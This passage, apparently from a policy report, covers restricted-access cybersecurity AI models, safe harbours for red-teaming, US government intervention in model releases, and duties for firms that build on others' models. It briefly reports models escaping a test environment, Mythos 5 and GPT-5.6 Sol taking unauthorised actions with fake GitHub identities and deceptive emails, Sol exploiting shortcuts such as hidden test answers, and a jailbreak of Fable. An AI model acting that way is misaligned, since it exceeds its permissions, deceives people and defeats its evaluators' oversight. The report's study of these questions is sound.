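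| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and building tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic has kept the division between the public and restricted versions, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that November's versions again share an underlying model. Approval for security work does not lift the biology safeguards, so biomedical researchers can apply through a separate programme. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and several other activities at every tier.

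### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started with a wider group of users. It had launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and a week after Project Glasswing began, it announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) objected to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and favored objective criteria and automated identity checks. Applicants could then request a higher tier with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests.

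In a test by OpenAI, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declined to write code to exploit a publicly known flaw in web software and offered to write a scanner that would find vulnerable systems. Given the same request, the version for approved users built a vulnerable server and the code to attack it, which a defender could use to check that a repair works.

OpenAI still limits its strongest cybersecurity models to a small group. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, describes two access levels in November, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for simulated attacks. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers and planned to include the rest within weeks. By then, Anthropic was accepting individuals for defensive work, which made the two companies' approaches much more alike. Google also had a programme that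 gave vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity restrictions.

Vetting users does not prevent the model itself from attacking the wrong target. According to Johnson, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to recognize which systems it must leave alone, using a simulation of the Hugging Face hack, in which the company's models had escaped a test environment. OpenAI also monitors the model for rule-breaking. An approved tester would be wise to block the model's access to other systems as well, so that a mistake cannot spread to them.

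### Access for independent researchers

Independent researchers may want to use a restricted model to examine other software, or to test the model itself. To examine software, they can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access using government photo identification, and OpenAI is admitting more individual researchers to Daybreak Blue. But Anthropic gives access for simulated attacks only to organisations, so a skilled researcher working alone cannot get it.

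Testing the model can be riskier for the researcher, because trying to defeat its safeguards looks like misuse and may violate the company's terms. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test models in good faith. A legal safe harbour would be a company's promise not to sue researchers who follow rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from having their accounts suspended for such work. A university or another independent body could approve applicants, or companies could offer a fair appeal, to limit companies' power to favour friendly researchers.

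A criminal could pretend to be a researcher, so a safe harbour needs conditions that somebody can check. The conditions could require researchers to register their accounts in advance, avoid other people's data and report dangerous findings privately. A company could still stop an attack in progress. It would give up only the ability to punish honest testing for producing embarrassing results.

Regulators have adopted parts of this idea. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing, subject to conditions such as responsible disclosure. But the companies assess evaluators' applications, so the promise does much less for a rejected researcher.

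Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, US prosecutors should not charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and research into AI models' biased or harmful answers may not count as security research. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into AI models' trustworthiness from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their platforms.

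AI companies pay some outsiders to look for weaknesses and give selected evaluators deeper access, though the companies may restrict what evaluators publish. These arrangements help, but the company chooses who does the testing and often what they test. A safe harbour would matter most to researchers studying a problem the company has not asked anyone to investigate.

### Who gets protection first

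One objection to letting AI companies choose who can use a restricted model for defense is that it can give some businesses an advantage over their competitors. Project Glasswing's early members included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and months of privileged access may have helped them against smaller rivals. Anthropic can reply that a patch to widely used software protects millions of people who never use the model. That is a good reason to start with such software, but it does not justify leaving the choice of members to one company for long.

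Published criteria make the choice of who gets access less arbitrary. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify with at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. These rules are demanding, but they let a firm work out what it lacks. An independent body could set similar criteria and hear appeals without running the model.

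Small and foreign organisations also wait longer. Anthropic gave early partners Mythos Preview in April, but did not open applications for the model's successors to individuals and ordinary companies until October. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by only four to seven months, so some defenders may have received access only when attackers were about to get something similar. Foreign firms face another difficulty because Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

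In the meantime, these organisations could still use a weaker public Claude model, with which customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, while OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits help pay for the models, but a small hospital still needs someone who can understand the results.

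Even the organisations with access cannot always repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severities, it had reported 1,596 flaws and confirmed patches for 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found this suspicious and criticised the company for asking outsiders to trust it without seeing the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

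Anthropic says it withholds details of a flaw until users have had time to install a patch. It normally publishes them 90 days after discovering the flaw or, if a patch appears within those 90 days, about 45 days after the patch. Many of the reports were still recent, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it admits that maintainers are overloaded, and some have asked it to send reports more slowly. By contrast, Johnson reports that software owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI disclosed when it announced GPT-6 Cyber in November, including hundreds in the core of the Linux operating system.

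The delay therefore depends heavily on who is available to make repairs. A large company can assign its own engineers, while many open-source projects rely on volunteers. For these projects, a developer could send reports only as fast as the maintainers can handle them, and pay people to check the findings and write patches before sending more.

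## Government power over model releases

A government can overrule a company's decision about who may use its model. The US government overruled Anthropic in June 2026, three days after the company released two new models, and two weeks later persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models, though it had no law written for either purpose.

### Five ways to act on a release

A government can offer to test a model, require its developer to disclose information, require approval before release, ask a court for an order, or restrict exports. The table uses American examples.

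| Method | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing, as in the June 2026 order | High score on a classified test of hacking ability | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) classifies the model; the developer chooses whether to submit it | Up to 30 days before release | The developer can decline to take part |
| Transparency duties, as in California | Training with more than a set amount of computing power | The developer decides on the release; the state's attorney general can sue over missing or false disclosures | Publication by the release date | The developer defends itself in court |
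| Approval before release, as in the proposed MONITOR Act | A plan to release an advanced model | A regulator | Whatever the law sets | Courts can normally review a US agency's refusal |
| Court order | Evidence that meets a standard set by law | A judge | 14 days, with a possible extension, for an emergency order made without hearing the developer; longer for an injunction | Appeal to a higher court |
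| Export control | A judgement that foreign access threatens national security | The Commerce Department | None for the control itself; normally 90 days for a licence decision | Appeal within the department; courts can review very little |

The fastest methods give a company the least chance to object. The Commerce Department can impose an export control in an afternoon, whereas a judge will usually want evidence and the company's reply. Under an approval system, the regulator decides before anyone depends on the model, so a mistaken refusal delays the developer but doesn't cut off existing customers. However, if the law sets no deadline, a regulator can block a release by not answering.

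### The executive order of 2 June

The government was already testing some models by agreement. In May, according to Tom's Hardware, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to let the government test their models before public release.

President Trump's order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to design a more formal process, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Agencies would develop a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems, and set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA, the US electronic spying agency, would decide which models qualify. The developer of such a model could give the government access for up to 30 days, then release it to "trusted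 partners" chosen with the government, and later to everyone else.

The order's terms do not authorise compulsory licensing or any other mandatory approval. Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version in May because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China. *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* (The Next Web) reports that the earlier version proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that officials had presented it as voluntary.

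OpenAI called the signed order an important step. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute also thought it was a step in the right direction, but he worried that vague criteria would let the NSA director "weaponize" the process against companies in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court.

Lawyers doubted that the process would stay voluntary in practice. Levi and colleagues note that the order does not penalize companies for staying out, but that companies that stay out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, asked whether officials might use early access to extract concessions from developers. On the day of the signing, the White House responded to fears of overreach by writing on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new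 models".

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved users. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that made it illegal to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic disabled both for everyone that evening because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. A company that sells online access may know a customer's email address and rough location, but it rarely knows the customer's nationality. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

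The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular goods or technology. The department does not have to publish such a letter or consult anyone outside government before sending it. Bloomberg obtained and published this one on 16 June. Cyber Security News, a trade news site, says the letter's legal basis is a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation known as section 744.22. That section deals with exports to the military intelligence services of certain countries, so it is a surprising basis for a ban that also applied to civilians, such as a Canadian accountant in Ohio.

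A company would normally challenge such a decision by appealing to the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, but the under secretary's superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had signed the letter. The 2018 law also exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, although a company can still argue that a decision is unconstitutional. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate.

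The under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision either and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### When is using a model an export?

Under US rules, an export can happen without anything crossing a border. If somebody inside the country releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, that is a "deemed export". For example, if an engineer in San Francisco shows a German colleague the plans for a controlled chip, the law treats this as an export to Germany. The rules normally exempt permanent residents and refugees.

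A colleague who has seen chip plans can carry them away in memory, but a user of a hosted model receives only answers, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. It is unsettled whether the developer exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets a reply, an issue raised in a Harvard Law Review blog essay. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised cloud companies that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and the law firm Mayer Brown calls the extension of controls to model access unprecedented.

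The government could argue that the distinction doesn't matter for national security, because a foreign spy looking for flaws in a power company's software needs the model's answers, not its weights. This is a good argument for controlling some answers, such as working attack code, but a weaker one for controlling every answer, as the directive did, including harmless ones such as recipes.

If answers do count as exports, firms that use a controlled model will have to know who is behind each request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to look also for indirect use, such as sales software that automatically sends employees' requests to the newest model. If the start-up had built its medical assistant on Fable 5, the hospital would have needed a licence for its Filipino nurses and Indian doctors to keep using the assistant,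 even if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans.

### Was the directive justified?

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. The jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of this. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the method had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws.

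One of Anthropic's two objections was that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. This is the marginal-risk argument from the debate over open weights, and it is a good reply to the demonstration. But it does not rule out the method exposing something worse, and the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in playing down the method.

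Anthropic also objected to the standard for a recall. It believes no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so if one were enough to justify a recall, nobody could release a new model. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts".

Bruce Schneier doubted that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If he was right, the government had little reason to single out the model's successors. The government may have had secret evidence that would answer this objection, but outsiders cannot assume it did when nobody has described any.

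A rule about users' nationality does nothing to prevent models from taking unauthorised actions, as two did in later tests. In July the AI Security Institute recorded 19 such actions against real people and organisations while testing the models' hacking skills, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the models had created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary users would not necessarily see this behaviour.

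### Two restricted launches on 26 June

Two weeks after the directive, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic could now give the model to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. According to Tech Policy Press, the list included major US companies and government agencies.

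So the less restricted model came back before the public one. This order makes sense if the government trusted the checks on Mythos users more than the safeguards built into Fable, since a known company with a contract is easier to hold to account than an anonymous subscriber. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security during that time.

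Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol was the most capable. Reuters reported that OpenAI gave access only to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes officials approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI complied with a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order. The June executive order did not provide for approving customers one by one, and the agencies had not finished the process it did provide for. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's products, so it had an obvious reason to agree. According to a person quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI was unhappy about the delay but expected the arrangement to be temporary.

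The published test results did not settle how dangerous Sol was. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI placed Sol below its "critical" level for cybersecurity because the model found bugs and parts of attacks but did not build a complete working attack by itself. In biology, a version without safeguards scored 68.3% on an expert test run by the non-profit SecureBio, compared with 59.7% for GPT-5.5. The evaluator METR could not measure Sol's abilities reliably because the model so often found shortcuts, such as hidden test answers, and government testers with 30 days would face the same difficulty.

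OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the restricted launch. Google took a similar approach that month, giving the government its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

### The framework that nobody may read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on 4 August, but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not.

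Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about the meeting. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but one person familiar with the meeting said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risk. Developers may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies. During this time, the company keeps the model in a secure environment, logs all access and limits its own employees' use.

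The limit on employees' use of models is a useful addition because most release rules don't cover internal use. But it lasts only as long as the review, and companies were told to submit models close to launch, when staff may already have been using them for some time.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall published weights if the review missed something. It also excludes the Chinese open models that most worry the US government. Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer their models for review, though American developers might. Nolan reports that some developers of open models fear customers will prefer closed products that look government-approved.

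Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the process "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing". Chris McGuire, who studies technology and security at the Council on Foreign Relations, described the decision not to publish as "baffling".

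There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the rest of the framework. Companies need to know who makes the decision, how long it can take and how to contest it, and publishing those facts would not help an attacker.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In August the NSA's deputy director called for access to "all" models but declined to name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which of the autumn's many releases were reviewed, or whether a review changed anything.

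At the end of September, the administration added a public agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, promising internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it.

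The commitments had no deadlines until December. The six companies have now agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they must set minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The commitments set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the auditing commitment by signing a contract on 31 December.

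### Duties already in law

The European Union, California and New York let developers decide whether to release a model without seeking government approval, but require them to assess dangers, publish or report certain information, and tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. All three use the computing power spent on training as a rough indicator of a model's capability.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
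|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations in training | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as in California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the weights | Publish a safety framework and, by release, a report on the model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
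| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | None | None |

The EU's basic duties apply to every general-purpose model, however small its provider. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk. A provider whose model reaches the higher threshold for systemic risk must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model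 should not be classified that way.

The EU's Code of Practice turns these general duties into procedures. Companies do not have to sign it, but signing gives them an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a signatory writes down in advance what level of risk it would find unacceptable, tests each model against that level and sends the Commission a report by the time it puts the model on the market. It must make an initial report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still have to obey the Act.

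The Commission receives the report but does not approve the model. If it later finds a serious danger, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict access or withdraw the model from the European market, and the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Levi and colleagues described the American approach as comparatively light-touch. That was a fair description of the voluntary order of 2 June, which they were discussing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used an unpublished letter to remove a product worldwide.

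California's law works mainly by holding companies to their own written commitments. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must follow this framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

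The weakness of this approach is that a company can promise very little. It can also release a dangerous model and still comply fully if it describes the danger honestly. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

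None of these laws would have settled the argument over Fable 5. A narrow jailbreak that exposed a few known flaws would probably not count as a serious incident under any of them, so Anthropic would not have had to report it. The disclosure rules would have given officials a record of how the company tested the safeguards, which is a better basis for a decision than one demonstration, but only the EU's law would have given them a formal way to act on that record.

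### Four proposals for Congress

Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills, but in mid-September *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By early December, there were three proposals to give the government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

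A fourth proposal comes from Anthropic, which would itself have to obey it. In October Politico published the confidential bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web described its contents in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | Who checks the model | How the government could stop it | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
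| FRONTIER Act, revised (Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | A new Commerce Department regulator could block a dangerous model | Stronger ones remain |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Stronger ones remain |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones remain |
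| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who would need no licence | A court could block a model if the government showed an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some; Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most of the three bills. The Republican Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced the original in July to set uniform national standards and avoid what its supporters called a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revision is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would therefore have power to block a model without a settled standard for using that power, which is close to what went wrong in June.

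Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. If so, developers would mainly gain a process set by Congress, with rules they can read in advance. The main drawback is that every advanced model would have to wait for approval, including those that turn out to be harmless.

The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Act is the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties, though just one Republican, Maloy, has backed it.

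Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, so the models that prompted the bill would be several versions out of date by then. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, so for more than a year the secretary could use them without most of the testing meant to inform those decisions.

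Anthropic's draft would best protect a developer against a repeat of what happened in June. Under the draft, the government would have had to show a judge why Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophe, and a few known software flaws would hardly have been enough. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The word "imminent" is a particular problem because the worst harm from a model may depend on what somebody does with it months later. The government might not be able to prove that an attack was coming until it was too late to stop it.

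The right standard probably depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. For a hosted model, the government could act after release under a fairly demanding test, since a court order would still withdraw the model from everyone. No order can recall published weights, so requiring approval before release makes more sense for them, at least for models near a dangerous threshold. The American framework does almost the reverse, since it subjects closed models to review and apparently leaves out open ones.

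Lawmakers who allow the government to halt a model should also consider the people already using it. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 without notice on the evening of Friday 12 June. For most this was an inconvenience, but a hospital that relied on the model to check drug doses would have needed time to bring back pharmacists to do the checks. Unless the danger is immediate, a regulator could give such customers a few days to switch to another model and still cut off everyone else at once if necessary.

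## Building an application on another company's model

The start-up in the medical example builds its product on a model that it did not train and cannot fully inspect. It may also lose access to the model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Hospitals will still hold the start-up responsible for what the assistant does. Its main tasks are to choose a model, read the documentation and usage policy, define the intended use, add safeguards, test the whole product and prepare for the model to change.

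### Choosing a model and defining the product

General rankings are a poor guide to how well a model suggests drug doses, so the start-up should test each candidate on that task. It could use several hundred anonymised records for which pharmacists have worked out the right dose. It should also choose between a hosted model, which comes with its developer's filters and monitoring, and an open-weight model, which the hospital can run itself but which would need safeguards from the start-up.

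Before building anything, the start-up should decide the highest error rate it will accept. Barrett and colleagues advise organisations to set limits on risk and to check against them before each major investment in development or deployment. A firm that sets its limit after spending its investors' money will be tempted to accept whatever error rate its application has.

The usage policy, meaning the contract terms on what customers may do with the model, can rule out a product. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors. A toy maker needs to know this before it writes any code. The medical start-up should look for terms on health advice, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check it, and for terms on what the model developer may do with patients' data.

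The start-up then writes down who will use the assistant, for which patients and for what decision. It might specify that the assistant suggests doses only for adults and that a doctor must check them. Sales staff have to keep to this description, because under the EU AI Act a system's intended purpose also depends on its advertising. A brochure that promises answers to "any clinical question" would broaden that purpose beyond the limits set in the instruction manual. The start-up should also list likely misuses, such as a tired doctor accepting every suggestion without reading it.

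### Safeguards and tests

Some safeguards work best outside the model, where they don't depend on how it behaves. The start-up could add ordinary software that compares each suggested dose with the maximum in a drug reference and shows no dose if the patient's kidney results are missing.

Tests of talking toys suggest that a product's safety depends heavily on the application developer. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, compared three toys. One was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Another was a stuffed rocket called Grok, whose maker, Curio, lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. When asked about dangerous household objects, the rocket usually refused to answer or referred the child to an adult, while the bear said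 where to find knives, pills and matches. The two toys may have used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their makers' safeguards.

The third toy, a robot called Miko 3, had a fault that no test of a language model would have found. Its speech recognition sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and the robot then talked about the game. The medical assistant could fail in a similar way if the software that scans paper notes lost a decimal point.

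Short tests can also miss failures that appear in longer conversations. Kumma usually changed the subject when researchers raised adult topics early in a conversation, but its safeguards failed in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. Miko 3 avoided much of this problem because it retained almost nothing from one question to the next, though this probably also made it duller.

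Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, testers have to repeat their questions. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in a hundred attempts. A tester who asks the question once has a 99% chance of missing the fault, while one who asks it 300 times has about a 95% chance of seeing it. A hospital whose staff asked the question 200 times a day would get an average of two dangerous answers a day.

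### Preparing for a different model

Developers of hosted models update and retire them, so the start-up should use a fixed version where it can, and repeat its tests before moving to a new one. The tests should report accuracy for separate groups of patients as well as the average, because accuracy could rise from 96% to 97% overall while falling from 95% to 80% for the one patient in twenty who has kidney disease. The start-up should also keep a second model tested and ready, and agree with the hospital on how staff will work if neither model is available.

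FoloToy made this task harder by letting customers choose Kumma's model on a web page. When the bear was running a model from the French company Mistral, it gave the researchers step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Each available model needs its own tests, because changing the model can change the product as much as changing the code.

### What the model developer has to disclose

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that integrate the model into their systems. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its usage policy, its size and general design, the format and maximum length of its inputs, its licence, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer may protect its trade secrets.

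Most of this information helps the start-up connect the model but tells it little about how the model fails. The list does not include safety test results, error rates for particular tasks, the computing power used in training or advance notice of changes. The start-up can still ask for more, because the documentation must give it a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to answer such requests within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

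A developer could satisfy much of the duty with a general warning that its model sometimes misreads numbers. But the start-up needs to know how often this happens, at what record lengths, and whether unusual values make it more likely. The developer may never have measured any of this.

A contract can cover some of the gaps. The start-up could ask for a fixed version for two years, six months' notice before the developer retires it, and reports of serious failures at other customers. A small firm has little power to negotiate with a developer that has thousands of customers, but if the start-up's product is high-risk, Article 25 requires the start-up and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access it will get.

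### When an application developer takes on a provider's duties

The start-up is already the provider of its own assistant. Article 25 also assigns a provider's duties to firms that take over another company's high-risk system or turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one.

| What the firm does | What it becomes |
|---|---|
| Sells a high-risk system made by another company under its own name | Provider of that system |
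| Substantially modifies another company's high-risk system, which remains high-risk | Provider of the modified system |
| Gives a system that was not high-risk a new, high-risk purpose | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Retrains a general-purpose model with more than a third of the original computing power | Provider of a general-purpose model |

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. Routine updates that follow a plan the provider assessed in advance are not substantial modifications.

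A company can change an AI system's purpose without any programming. Suppose a recruitment agency buys a general writing assistant and instructs it to rank job applicants. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a statement in the original terms can leave the agency with a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. These duties will start with the rest of the postponed high-risk rules.

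The last row of the table comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. Suppose the model developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, so that the threshold is 10²⁵. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token. If the model has 400 billion parameters, the original training covered about 12.5 trillion tokens. The start-up fine-tunes the whole model on 100,000 patient records of 5,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times:

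6 × (4 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (1.5 × 10⁹ tokens) = 3.6 × 10²¹ operations

That is about 2,800 times less than the threshold. The start-up would have to train on more than four trillion tokens to cross it.

A firm may not know how much computing power the developer used, and the required documentation does not have to include it. If the firm cannot estimate the amount either, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. In the example, the threshold would fall from 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A developer can therefore make the rule stricter for its customers by keeping the figure secret, though the start-up would still be far below the threshold.

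The Commission calls the one-third test indicative and has left room to revise it, but its *General FAQ* still gives the same figure. Few firms are likely to reach that threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the EU AI Office also expected this before the guidelines appeared.

The test spares small firms much paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. A relative threshold also rises with the amount used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a firm could add almost 10²⁶ without reaching the threshold, while a company that trained a new model with just over 10²⁵ would face the Act's duties for systemic risk.

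### Who should control modifications?

Williams and colleagues examine what lawmakers could do about firms that modify a model, for example by fine-tuning it or adding software that lets it plan or use tools. Such a firm can raise the risk, even unintentionally, by making the model more capable or weakening its safeguards. A laboratory that improves a model's grasp of chemistry for drug research may also make it more useful to someone making poisons. The danger is greater if the original model is very capable or if anyone can download its weights.

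| Option | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate the firms that modify models | Require them to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents | Puts the duty on the firm that made the change | The firms are numerous and varied, and many know little about the original model |
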